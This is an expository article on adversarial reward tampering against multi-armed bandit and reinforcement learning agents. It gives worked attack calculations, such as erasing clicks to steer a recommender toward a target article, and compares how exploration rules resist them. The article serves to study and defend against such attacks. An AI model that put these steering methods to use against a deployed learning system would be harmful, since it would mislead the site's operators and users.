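# How far an adversary can steer bandit and reinforcement learning agents, and how exploration limits it

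## Learning by trial, and how tampering with rewards steers it

The multi-armed bandit is a simple mathematical model of learning by trial and error. A learner faces K options, called arms or actions. In each of T rounds, it picks one action and receives a reward drawn from that action's own fixed distribution, which the learner doesn't know at the start. It doesn't see the rewards the other actions would have given. William Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently.

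Such learners are now common on websites. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) treated the choice of stories for Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem and tested their method on a log of more than 33 million events. Each article is an action, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, so an article's mean reward is its click-through rate.

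In a simple example, a site has only two articles, A and B. Readers shown A click on it half the time (a mean reward of 0.5), readers shown B click on it one time in five (0.2), and T = 100,000 readers visit. These rates are much higher than real ones, but they keep the arithmetic simple. A site that knew them would always show A and collect about 50,000 clicks. Always showing B would collect about 20,000.

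The difference between those totals is the usual yardstick for a learner. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines regret as the expected reward of always playing the best action, minus the summed mean rewards of the actions the learner actually picked:

regret = T × (best mean) − (sum over rounds of the chosen action's mean)

An action's gap is the difference between the best mean and its own mean. Here B has a gap of 0.3, so each showing of B adds 0.3 to regret, and a learner that always shows B ends with a regret of 30,000. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

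To get there the learner has to explore, choosing actions that currently look worse. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a two-action example to show what can happen otherwise. A learner that tries each action once and then always picks the greedy action, the one with the highest average reward so far, can keep choosing the worse action forever. On the two-article site this happens at least one time in ten. If the first reader shown A does not click (probability 0.5) and the first reader shown B does (probability 0.2), A's average is 0 while B's always stays above 0, so the site never shows A again. This can happen without any tampering, and an adversary who wanted the same outcome would only have to erase A's first few clicks.

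### Four ways to explore

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest remedy. With probability 1 − ε the site shows the article with the best click rate so far, and with probability ε it shows one picked at random from all the articles. Many versions shrink ε over time, because exploring at a constant rate loses a fixed amount of reward per round.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. In one common version the bonus is 3σ√(log t / N), where t is the current round, N is the number of times the learner has tried the action and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. The site can therefore show an article either because readers click on it or because the site has hardly shown it yet.

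Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, keeps a probability distribution over each action's mean reward and updates it after every reward. It picks each action with the probability that the action is best, given the data. To do this, the site draws a click rate for each article from the article's current distribution and shows the article with the highest draw.

Exp3 keeps a weight for each action and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it divides the chosen action's loss (1 minus the reward) by the probability of picking that action, then reduces the action's weight exponentially in the result. The division corrects for the learner seeing fewer losses from actions it rarely picks. Exp3's regret guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards set in advance, so the rewards need not come from fixed distributions.

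According to Foster and Rakhlin, a well-tuned epsilon-greedy learner is guaranteed regret of order T^(2/3), while UCB and Exp3 are guaranteed about √T in the worst case. UCB's regret grows only with log T when the gaps are fixed. For T = 100,000, T^(2/3), √T and log T are about 2,150, 316 and 11.5, leaving out constants and other factors that can be large.

Whether exploration responds to rewards matters more to an adversary. Slivkins calls exploration adaptive if it does and non-adaptive if it follows a schedule regardless of the rewards. Epsilon-greedy is non-adaptive. UCB, Thompson sampling and Exp3 explore an action less when its rewards look poor, which reduces regret when the rewards are genuine but also lets whoever controls the rewards influence the exploration. The exploration mass is the probability that a rule puts on actions other than the greedy one, either in a single round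 or summed over all rounds.

### An adversary between the world and the learner

Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an adversary who can alter rewards before they reach the learner. In each round, the learner picks an action, which produces a true reward. The adversary sees the action, the reward and all earlier rounds, then chooses an amount, possibly zero or negative, to subtract from the reward. The learner receives only the altered reward and does not know about the tampering. Large recommendation systems often choose articles, collect clicks and update their rules in separate modules, and Jun and colleagues point out that tampering can happen where one module joins the click to the article or passes the pair on.

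The adversary wants the learner to nearly always choose a target action that is not the best one. Formally, the attack succeeds if the learner picks the target in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds and the total tampering is also a vanishing share of T. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses the same definition. On the two-article site the target is B, so a successful attack loses the site close to the full 30,000 clicks. With more actions, an adversary may get everything they wanted while doing the site little damage, for example by promoting the second-best article. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, notes that the target need not be the worst action and that the adversary may not care about the learner's regret at all.

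The standard measure of tampering is the budget C, the sum over all rounds of the absolute difference between the genuine reward and the altered one. Erasing one click adds 1 to C.

How far an adversary can steer a learner with a given budget depends on when the adversary has to commit. The adversary of Jun and colleagues is action-aware, meaning that it sees which article the site has shown before deciding what to do. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies an action-blind adversary. In each round, the learner sets its probability of picking each action, and the environment generates a reward for every action. The adversary sees the probabilities and rewards and can change any of the rewards before the learner draws its action. The budget counts the largest change in each round, even if the learner does not pick the action whose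 reward was changed. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls the action-aware adversary "strong" and the action-blind one "medium".

Neither model covers every form of interference. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on corrupting the human preference data used to train language models, also lists bandit attacks that replace the learner's chosen action or falsify the context, meaning the information about the user. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, doubt that the standard adversary is realistic. They object that nobody can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real restaurant customers round after round. People can, however, register fake accounts and add false reviews for any restaurant, while the standard adversary can change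 only the rating of the one the system recommended last. Proofs still usually start from the standard model, and withstanding an adversary with full control of the reward channel is a hard test for a learning rule.

### What steering costs

Suppose first that the adversary knows all the mean rewards. Jun and colleagues call its best-known strategy the oracle attack. Whenever the learner picks an action other than the target, the adversary lowers the reward just enough to put that action's mean a small margin below the target's. It leaves the target's own rewards unchanged.

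On the two-article site, a blunt version of the attack is to erase every click on A. The site then receives the same rewards as it would if nobody ever clicked on A and one reader in five clicked on B. No learning rule can distinguish these two cases from the rewards alone. In the second case the site should show B, so a rule that learns well will learn to show B. The regret guarantees of the four rules still hold, but they apply to the tampered rewards and don't limit how many real clicks the site loses.

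The total change an adversary must make to the rewards is roughly the number of non-target choices times the change needed per choice. If users click on A half the times it is shown, erasing every click reduces the reward by 0.5 per showing on average, or about 500 over 1,000 showings.

The learner's regret limits how often it shows A. In the tampered world A yields 0 and B yields 0.2, so each showing of A adds 0.2 to the regret. If the learner's regret in that world is 400, it shows A 2,000 times, and the adversary controls 98 per cent of the site's choices by changing rewards by a total of about 1,000. For learners with regret of order log T, Jun and colleagues prove that the oracle attack succeeds and that the expected total change to the rewards is also of order log T. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, show more generally that the total change needed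 to steer any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T is a vanishing share of T.

Raising the target's rewards also works, but the total change the adversary must make grows faster with the number of rounds, T. To give B the same lead of 0.2 over an untouched A, the adversary must raise B's mean reward from 0.2 to 0.7, which again takes a change of 0.5 per choice. It must now make that change whenever the learner picks B, which is almost every round if the attack works. Jun and colleagues conclude that the total change needed to raise the target must grow linearly with T. In their simulations with two actions, lowering the better action's rewards required a total change that grew logarithmically.

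An action-blind adversary loses much of this advantage against a learner that randomises. It does not know in which rare rounds the site will show A, so to make every showing of A look like a failure, it has to erase A's click in every round where there would have been one, about 50,000 in all. The following figures are averages for the two-article site.

| Times the learner picks A | Lowering A, action-aware | Raising B, action-aware | Lowering A, action-blind, against a randomising learner | Reward the learner loses |
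|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 | 29,970 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 | 29,700 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 | 27,000 |

The protection in the fourth column comes entirely from the random draw. UCB makes no random draw. Given the same history, it always picks the same action, so an adversary who sees its action probabilities (1 for that action, 0 for the rest) knows what it will pick. Lykouris and colleagues make this point about deterministic rules in general. They also warn that a learner that permanently discards an action once it looks clearly worse can lose the best one to tampering in the first log T rounds or so, after which the adversary no longer needs to tamper.

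The attacker must also choose what fraction of A's clicks to erase. Erasing three in five would lower A's mean to 0.2, which ties it with the other action, and would remove an average of 0.3 clicks per showing of A. Erasing four in five leaves a margin of 0.1 and removes 0.4 clicks per showing, and erasing all of them leaves a margin of 0.2 and removes 0.5. The stronger attack usually erases fewer clicks in total, because a learner needs more trials to tell two similar actions apart. For UCB, the number of trials grows roughly with one over the margin squared. Halving the margin from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore quadruples the showings of A and about triples the total number of erased clicks, even though fewer are erased per showing.

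Real adversaries rarely know the actions' mean rewards. They can crudely subtract the same constant from every non-target reward, but Jun and colleagues show that this succeeds only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between a better action's mean and the target's. If the constant is too small, the learner settles on another action. An adversary who guesses too high changes the rewards more than necessary. Their main contribution is an attack that estimates the means as it runs and nearly matches the oracle attack, which knows them. In one simulation against epsilon-greedy, with a gap of 0.1, the learner picked the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without an attack.

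Click fraud is a real example of lowering the competition. Lykouris and colleagues describe bots that search for a term to bring up a rival's ad and then do not click on it, so that the ad appears unpopular. Other manipulation promotes the target instead, as when sellers pay for five-star reviews of their own products. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, found a case in which an adversary needs to do this. Their adversary plants fake records before the learner starts work, using as few as possible, and each record must carry a valid rating. If the target's mean is very close to the lowest possible rating, the adversary cannot push the other actions clearly below it. The attack on UCB that needs the fewest records then has to promote the target, and about two thirds of the fake records are for the target. For a fixed number of actions, the total number of fake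 records grows as about T^(2/3), which is still slower than T, compared with log T when the target's mean is well above the lowest rating. On the two-article site, the lowest rating is 0 and B's mean is 0.2, so the adversary has enough room to succeed by lowering A alone.

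## Four ways to measure resilience

Researchers measure a learner's resilience to tampered rewards in at least four ways, and a learner that does well on one measure can do badly on another. The measures are easy to compute for a simple learner on the two-article site. In each round, this learner shows the article with the better average so far with probability 0.95 and the other article with probability 0.05. This is epsilon-greedy with a constant ε of 0.1, because half of the random picks land on the article with the better average.

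### How much an adversary can capture, and at what price

The capture limit is the largest share of rounds that an adversary with an unlimited budget can give to the target. Against the simple learner, the adversary can decide which article looks better but cannot change the 5 per cent. Jun and colleagues note that an adversary has no influence on epsilon-greedy's exploratory picks, so it can capture only the remaining rounds. B's share therefore cannot exceed 95 per cent, and over 100,000 rounds the site shows A about 5,000 times, however many clicks the adversary erases.

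The limit applies only to the agent's choices. An adversary who gives B its 95 per cent also makes B look like the better article in the site's records, and people may act on those records. Jun and colleagues mention clinical trials, where tampering could mislead researchers about whether a treatment beats the control.

The steering cost is the smallest budget that achieves steering, as a function of T. Strictly speaking, no budget steers the simple learner, because A's share of the rounds does not shrink to zero as T grows. We instead measure the budget needed to hold B at its limit. Lowering A's average to B's takes 0.3 erased clicks per showing of A, or about 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 in total.

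Unlike UCB, this learner shows A equally often whether A looks slightly worse or much worse, so the adversary would gain nothing extra by erasing all of A's roughly 2,500 clicks.

Steering the simple learner takes total manipulation of 0.015T, so ten times the traffic requires ten times the manipulation. Other learning rules require far less. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) proves that the manipulation needed for UCB and Thompson sampling grows only as √log T, up to smaller factors. Such a result requires both an attack that achieves this rate and a proof that no attack can succeed with less manipulation.

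These figures are for an action-aware adversary. An action-blind adversary has to lower A's reward in every round, so it would need about 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,000.

An adversary may also need to avoid detection. In a study of stealthy attacks, Wang, Wang and Wang find that a statistical test for changes in an action's rewards easily detects most existing attacks. Whether an attack can succeed undetected against epsilon-greedy or a standard form of UCB depends on the environment and on the reward in the first round.

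### What a limited budget does to regret

An adversary may not have the budget to hold the target at its limit. The regret curve plots the learner's regret against the adversary's budget C. For the simple learner, the curve is close to a straight line.

When nobody tampers, the site shows B in about 5,000 rounds, so its clean regret is 1,500. Now suppose the adversary erases C of A's clicks, starting from the first round. After n showings of A, the site has recorded about 0.5n − C clicks on it, and A's average climbs past B's 0.2 once n exceeds C/0.3. The site shows A in only one round in twenty while B leads, so this takes C/0.015 rounds. In each of those rounds the site loses 0.27 more clicks on average than it would without tampering, because it shows B with probability 0.95 instead of 0.05. The total is

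regret ≈ 1,500 + 18C

until C reaches 1,500 and regret reaches 28,500. Each erased click costs the site 18 real ones.

Theorists mostly study the shape of this curve for large T, especially the breaking budget, the C at which regret becomes linear in T. Wang and colleagues give guarantees for K actions against an action-aware adversary. A learner that knows C in advance can limit the regret added by tampering to order KC. For an unknown C, one of their algorithms has regret of order √(KT) + KC² and another has regret of order KC√T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with two actions, T = 100,000 and C = 100, KC is 200, KC² is 20,000 and KC√T is about 63,000. Both bounds for an unknown C become linear in T once C is of order √T. Against an action-blind adversary, a learner can withstand budgets up to order T.

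Knowing C helps in larger problems too. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) study linear bandits, in which d numbers describe each action and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Given C, their rule has regret of order √(dT log K) + dC, even if the weights change from round to round. Earlier work had shown that no rule can avoid the dC term. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) also cover a learner that does not know C. Their rule keeps regret at order d√T if C is at most √T, but regret can be linear in T when C is larger. They prove that low clean regret forces a low breaking budget, so this threshold is about the best that a learner with near-optimal clean regret can have.

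### What share of the reward survives

With the simple learner, the site collects 48,500 of a possible 50,000 clicks. The learner nevertheless rates very poorly by its breaking budget, because its clean regret, 0.015T, is linear in T even before the adversary does anything.

Zuo therefore uses the competitive ratio, the share of the best possible total reward that a learner is guaranteed to collect. Let REW be the sum of the true mean rewards of the chosen actions and OPT be T times the best mean. A learner has a competitive ratio of 1 − ε if, with high probability and for any budget that is a vanishing share of T,

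REW ≥ (1 − ε) × OPT − o(T)

where o(T) is a shortfall that becomes negligible relative to T as T grows. On the two-article site the simple learner's ratio is 0.97. The adversary can keep B ahead for only about C/0.015 rounds, a vanishing share of T whenever C is. If readers never clicked on B, the ratio would be 0.95, and that is what the rule can guarantee for any pair of articles.

A guarantee about vanishing shares needs care when applied to a real site, which has only one T and one C. At T = 100,000, a budget of 1,500 is enough to capture the simple learner for the whole run. If that budget grew in proportion to √T, it would be 15,000 at T = 10 million, but capturing the learner for the whole run would require 150,000.

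Zuo abandons regret as a measure because an action-aware adversary can inflict linear regret on any low-regret learner with a budget that is a vanishing share of T. Knowing C does not solve the problem, because rules that use it have a regret guarantee of order C when the stated C is large, even if nobody tampers. The same argument rules out a competitive ratio of exactly 1, although a learner can get arbitrarily close. Zuo leaves open whether a better benchmark exists.

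### Where the measures disagree

The table below compares the simple learner with three other rules on the two-article site, for T = 100,000 and an action-aware adversary. One of the three alternates between the articles for the first tenth of the rounds and then always shows the one that did better.

| Rule | Largest share for B | Cost of reaching that share | Clean regret | Regret at C = 1,000 | Competitive ratio on this site |
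|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other article 5% of the time | 95% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 19,500 | 0.97 |
| Other article 1% of the time | 99% | 300 | 300 | 29,700 | 0.994 |
| Alternate for 10,000 rounds, then settle | 95% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.97 |
| Toss a coin every round | 50% | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0.70 |

The coin toss has the lowest capture limit, and no adversary can steer it. It also has the worst competitive ratio, because the site loses 30 per cent of its clicks whether or not anyone attacks. Cutting exploration from 5 per cent to 1 per cent improves the ratio but lets an adversary achieve capture with a fifth of the effort.

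The rule that alternates and then settles matches the simple learner on every measure except the regret curve. An adversary with a budget of 1,000 does the rule no harm but makes the simple learner lose 18,000 clicks. The rule's curve stays flat until the budget C reaches about 1,500, then jumps to 28,500.

The coin toss also shows that regret and steering are different harms, since it has high regret although nobody is steering it. An adversary who promotes the second-best article steers the site but causes little regret. If the site had a third article with a click rate of 0.49, showing it in every round would lose only 1,000 clicks in 50,000. Jun and colleagues imagine an adversary who always shows readers from one political camp articles chosen to reinforce or change their opinions. Lost clicks would be a poor measure of that harm. Wang and colleagues instead study an adversary who wants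 high regret and has no particular target.

A bound on regret limits steering when the target is much worse than the best action, because the learner cannot choose the target more often than its regret divided by the target's gap. With a regret of 1,500, the learner can show B at most 5,000 times. The third article has a gap of 0.01, so the same regret would allow 150,000 showings, and the bound has no effect because there are only 100,000 rounds.

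### Withstanding an attack and recovering from it

The simple learner and the rule that settles also behave differently after an attack. Suppose readers keep coming after round 100,000 but the adversary has left. If the second site settled on B, it will show B forever. The simple learner keeps trying A. If the adversary erased only as many clicks as it needed to, A regains the lead within a few dozen rounds. If the adversary used its 1,500 erasures early, by erasing every click on A for the first 60,000 rounds, A needs about 40,000 more rounds to recover.

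In engineering, robustness often means performing well during a disturbance, and resilience means recovering afterwards. Researchers who study learning agents don't use the words consistently.

*RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) defines resilience and robustness by the size of an attack. It studies deep reinforcement learning agents, which use a neural network to choose a series of actions. The adversary alters what the trained agents observe, not their rewards. Resilience is the smallest number of altered observations that causes the maximum loss of total reward. Robustness concerns the largest loss an adversary can cause with a fixed number of alterations. Resilience in this sense is close to a steering cost, and robustness is close to a point on the regret curve. Neither involves recovery.

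To measure both, Behzadan and Hsu trained a second agent as the adversary. At each step it could do nothing or pay a cost of 1 to force the action with the lowest estimated value. The task was CartPole, a simulation in which an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns one point per step, up to 500. They attacked agents trained with three common algorithms:

| Algorithm | Alterations needed for a loss of about 490 points | Points lost to five alterations |
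|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 224 |

Both measures rank the agents in the same order, but the loss from five alterations separates them much more clearly. The counts depend on the adversary's training, so a better adversary might need fewer alterations. They also assume that every alteration forces the intended action, which may not hold in real attacks.

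In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) treat resilience as recovery. They define it as the expected total reward from a disturbed state onwards, with no further disturbances, and robustness as the expected total reward while disturbances are acting. A power grid is robust if it runs steadily despite sensor noise and voltage fluctuations, and resilient if it can resume operation after an earthquake causes a blackout. A system can have either quality without the other, and Li and colleagues criticise earlier work on multi-agent learning for using the two words interchangeably. Across more than 82,000 experiments, a combination of better training settings raised robustness by about 35 per cent and resilience by about 60 per cent on average.

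They too test agents with fixed policies, so recovery means getting the system out of a bad state. A bandit learner instead has to correct a false estimate, which it can do only by trying the neglected action again.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) makes the same distinction for agents that help run power grids. One of its measures of resilience is the area between the reward curves of a disturbed and an undisturbed agent. On the two-article site, that area would be the extra regret, so the regret curve reflects both slow recovery and weak resistance.

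Resilience has no standard definition for exploration rules, and general usage also varies. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the ability to recover from perturbations "local robustness". *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), which tests agents on simulated household tasks, treats stability under stress as one part of resilience. *Adversarial Resilience of Poisson-Process Submodular Maximization over Matroids, and Full-Bandit Learning* (Aggarwal, 2026) calls an optimisation algorithm resilient if its result worsens at most in proportion to the size of the errors in the values it receives. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) comes closest to exploration. It considers groups of bandit learners that receive inflated rewards for poor actions while they explore, and divides resilience into recoverability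 and durability.

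## Epsilon-greedy: exploration the adversary cannot influence

Under epsilon-greedy, the designer fixes a schedule ε_1, ε_2, … in advance. In round t the learner explores with probability ε_t and otherwise exploits by picking the greedy action. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that a suitable schedule proportional to 1/t keeps clean regret at order log T.

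Suppose the two-article site uses ε_t = min(1, 2c/t) with c = 5. The first ten readers each see a random article. Reader 1,000 gets a random article with probability 1 per cent, and reader 100,000 with probability 0.01 per cent.

### Keeping the target ahead

The attack that Jun and colleagues designed for this rule requires no knowledge of the mean rewards, the schedule or T. The adversary only has to know K and the noise level σ, and to choose a small failure probability δ. It does nothing when the learner picks the target. When the learner picks another action, the adversary lowers the reward by the smallest amount that makes this condition true:

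chosen action's recorded average ≤ target's average − 2β(N)

Here N is the number of times the learner has picked the target so far, and

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) × log(π²KN²/(3δ)) )

β(N) allows for bad luck in the rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action's genuine average stays within β of its true mean throughout the run, where β depends on how often the learner has tried that action. The margin shrinks as the target collects more rewards.

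To work out the change, the adversary adds up the recorded rewards of the chosen action, including the new one, and compares the sum with the highest total the condition allows:

change = max(0, recorded total − number of picks × (target's average − 2β(N)))

Suppose the site has shown B 10,000 times, with an average of 0.2, and now shows A for the fortieth time. For clicks σ is at most 0.5, and with δ = 0.05 the margin 2β(N) is about 0.068. The adversary must then keep A's average at or below 0.132, which is a total of 5.27 over forty showings. If A's recorded total was 5 and the new reader clicks, the total rises to 6 and the adversary subtracts 0.73. If the reader does not click, the total stays at 5 and the adversary changes nothing.

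After such a step, A's average stays the same until the site shows A again, while B's average may fall. But B's average stays less than β(N) away from its true mean, so it can fall by less than 2β(N) after the adversary sets the margin, and B keeps its lead. Jun and colleagues use this argument to prove, by induction over rounds, that the learner picks the target in every exploitation round, provided that the genuine averages stay within their bounds.

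The adversary cannot influence the exploration rounds, because their random draws do not depend on past rewards. At most, it can control every exploitation round. The number of times exploration picks each action stays close to its expected value, the sum of ε_t over all rounds divided by K.

### What the attack costs

Call that expected number n. On the two-article site, n is 5 from the first ten rounds plus 5 × (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/100,000), or about 51. At 0.3 per showing, the adversary needs a budget of about 15 to bring A level with B, plus more for the margin. It then gets all but about 51 of the site's 100,000 choices.

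Jun and colleagues' main theorem for epsilon-greedy adds the allowance for noise. Let an action's lead be the amount by which its mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it does not. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the budget the attack uses is less than

n⁺ × (sum of the leads) + (K − 1) × n⁺ × (β(n⁺) + 3β(N⁻))

where n⁺ = n + √(3n log(K/δ)) is a cautious upper estimate of the exploratory picks per action, and N⁻ is a cautious lower estimate of the target's picks. The first term pays for the real differences between the actions. The second pays for luck and for the safety margin, and the adversary may incur it even for an action that is worse than the target.

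For the site, again with δ = 0.05, n⁺ is about 75 and the bound is about 47, of which 22 comes from A's lead and 25 from noise. This bound is a worst case that holds with probability 0.9, and the adversary should need much less in a typical run. The theorem also guarantees the adversary at least 99,865 rounds.

The noise term matters less as T grows. If ε_t = cK/t, then n is close to c log T, and Jun and colleagues show that the budget is at most of order

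(sum of the leads) × log T + σK√log T

up to factors of order log log T. Ten times as many readers add only about 11.5 exploratory showings of A to the site's 51, and about 3.5 to the budget.

Their simulations used two actions with normally distributed rewards, the schedule ε_t = 1/t, and 1,000 runs of 100,000 rounds each. With σ fixed at 0.1, the average budget grew in proportion to log t, and faster when the better action had a larger lead. They then fixed the lead at 1 and varied σ. As their formula predicts, the budget eventually grew in proportion to log t for every σ, but this took longer when the rewards were noisier.

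The learner explored very little in these runs. With two actions, a 1/t schedule produces about five non-target picks in 10,000 rounds, which fits the six that Jun and colleagues observed under attack. The simulations confirm the growth rate, but they don't test the attack on a learner that explores heavily. In a separate simulation of the cruder constant attack, subtracting 1.2 worked against a lead of 1, but subtracting 0.8 did not.

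### Rewards that have to look real

On a site that records clicks, the attack can require rewards that never occur in the log. After a single showing of B, the margin 2β(1) is about 3.1, so the adversary would have to record a reward below −2 for A's first reader. Jun and colleagues assume that rewards can take any value and note that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis.

On this site the adversary can avoid the problem by erasing every click on A, so that B leads from its first click onwards. The adversary then has to erase about 25 clicks rather than 15, which is still very few for 100,000 readers.

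An adversary who can only add fake records needs more of them, but the schedule again determines how many. For epsilon-greedy, Zeng and colleagues show that this number is proportional to the number of times the agent genuinely picks the action, including all future exploratory picks. Ignoring the noise margin, the multiplier for the site is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.2 − 0) = 1.5, so about 76 fake records of readers who saw A and did not click would offset the 51 genuine showings.

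The attack needs far more fake records if the target's mean is already the lowest possible reward. Suppose nobody ever clicks on B, and the adversary can plant records only before launch. It has to plant clicks on B, which up to 100,000 genuine non-clicks will dilute, and non-clicks on A, which up to 51 genuine clicks will dilute. For B to stay ahead until the end, the number of fake records on A times the number on B must exceed 100,000 × 51. The adversary needs the fewest records if it splits them equally, with about 2,260 on each article. Zeng and colleagues use a general version of this argument to show that a total of order √(TK log T) is enough when ε_t is proportional to K/t.

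In both of these models, fake records can also reduce exploration, because each one advances the learner's round counter. If an adversary planted 1,000 records before launch, the first real reader would arrive at round 1,001, where the site explores with probability 1 per cent instead of 100 per cent. The adversary still couldn't influence exploration through the rewards, but it would have skipped the rounds with the most exploration. A site can prevent this by counting the articles it has shown instead of the records in its log.

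### Why no cheaper attack exists

A cleverer adversary might hope to steer epsilon-greedy with a budget that grows more slowly than log T. Zuo proved that this is impossible. The theorem covers two actions with normally distributed rewards, a gap of Δ between them and the schedule 2c/t. If T is large enough and the adversary spends no more than

cΔ log T / 6

then with probability 0.8 the learner picks the better action in more than a quarter of the rounds.

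The proof assumes the opposite, that the target gets at least three quarters of the rounds. Exploration can account for at most 2c log T of them, so the learner must pick the target greedily at some point in the second half of the run. By then it has picked the better action at least 0.5c log T times while exploring. The learner picks the target greedily only if the better action's recorded average is below the target's, and once T is large, chance can explain at most two thirds of the gap Δ. The adversary must supply the remaining Δ/3 for each of those exploratory picks, a total of at least 0.5c log T × Δ/3.

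On the two-article site the formula gives 2.9, well below the 15 calculated above. The theorem does not apply there, because its proof needs enough exploratory picks for the gap to exceed 3β. That takes about 890 picks when the gap is 0.3 and σ = 0.5. Reaching that many with c = 5 would require log T to be about 356, far beyond any real number of readers. The theorem is useful for the growth rate, since it shows that the attack of Jun and colleagues is optimal up to a constant factor. For a particular site, the direct count of exploratory showings is a better guide.

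UCB and Thompson sampling lack this protection, and an adversary can steer them with a budget of order √log T. An earlier version of the same work, Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), suggested that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised rules such as epsilon-greedy.

### Slower decay buys protection at full price

If the number of exploratory picks sets the adversary's budget, a designer can raise that budget by letting ε decay more slowly, for example as ε_t = t^(−1/3). Up to a logarithmic factor, this is the schedule behind epsilon-greedy's gap-independent T^(2/3) regret guarantee. The exploration probabilities then add up to about 1.5 × T^(2/3), or 3,231 for 100,000 readers, and each article gets half of these exploratory showings.

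The table compares this schedule with two that decay as 1/t, all capped at 1. The budgets leave out the noise margin.

| Schedule | Exploratory showings of each article | Budget to steer | Clean regret from exploration | Budget at T = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/t | 51 | 15 | 15 | 22 |
| 111/t | 433 | 130 | 130 | 207 |
| t^(−1/3) | 1,615 | 485 | 485 | 10,443 |

In every row, the adversary's budget equals the clean regret from exploration. Without an attack, the site loses 0.3 clicks on average each time exploration shows B. Under attack, the adversary has to remove 0.3 clicks on average each time exploration shows A. The totals match because a uniform draw shows the two articles equally often. The site therefore loses one click when there is no attack for every unit the designer adds to the budget the adversary needs.

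The table includes the middle row because 10/t is less exploration than theory recommends. Auer and colleagues use ε_t = min(1, aK/(d²t)), where d is a known lower bound on the gap between the best action and the next best. Their guarantee of logarithmic regret holds when a is large enough, for example above 5. With d = 0.3 and a = 5, the schedule is about 111/t. A site that uses 10/t risks extra regret from exploiting the wrong article, and the table does not include that regret.

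Auer and colleagues also found the schedule hard to tune. On seven test problems with two or ten actions, each run for 100,000 rounds, a well-tuned epsilon-greedy rule almost always performed best, but no single value of the constant worked reasonably well on all seven. Regret grew linearly when the constant was too low, and stayed logarithmic but larger than necessary when it was too high. A designer who tunes for clean regret alone will therefore look for the smallest constant that works, which also makes the learner easy to steer.

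The speed of decay has a larger effect on an action-blind adversary. With the schedule 10/t, most exploratory showings come early. If the adversary erases A's click in every round up to about round 1,720, whether or not the site shows A, it spoils 30 of the 51 showings. The other 21 bring A's average back up to 0.2 only around round 100,000. This plan takes about 860 erased clicks, a number that grows roughly as T^0.6, so even an action-blind adversary can steer this learner by erasing clicks in a fraction of the T rounds that shrinks toward zero as T grows. With t^(−1/3), the same plan requires tampering until about round 46,500 and erasing about 23,000 clicks, a number that grows in proportion to T.

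Slow decay of the exploration rate also helps the site recover after an attack. Suppose an action-aware adversary erases every click on A for 100,000 rounds and then leaves. A needs about two clean showings for every three spoiled ones on record to retake the lead. With a rate of 10/t, A needs only 34 clean showings, but the site now shows it to one reader in 20,000, and less often as time goes on, so recovery takes nearly 90 million more readers. With t^(−1/3), A needs 1,077 clean showings and gets them from about 115,000 more readers.

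With more than two actions, the adversary's budget and the clean regret are no longer equal, though the exploration schedule still scales both. Clean regret depends on how far each action falls below the best one, while the budget depends on how far the better actions exceed the target. If the site adds a third article with a click rate of 0.49 and uses ε_t = min(1, 15/t), it explores each article about 49 times and loses about 15 clicks by exploring. An adversary promoting the third article has to overcome a lead of only 0.01, which takes about half a click in total before adding the noise margin.

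## UCB and Thompson sampling: exploration the adversary can switch off

Unlike epsilon-greedy, UCB always tries the action with the highest index, which is the action's recorded average plus the bonus of 3σ√(log t / N). The bonus shrinks each time the learner tries the action and grows between tries, but only with the square root of log t. An adversary who pushes an action's average far down can therefore delay the next try for a very long time.

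Suppose the action's average lies a margin m below the target's, and the learner has picked the target so often that the target's own bonus is negligible. The learner then returns to the action at about round

exp( N × (m / 3σ)² )

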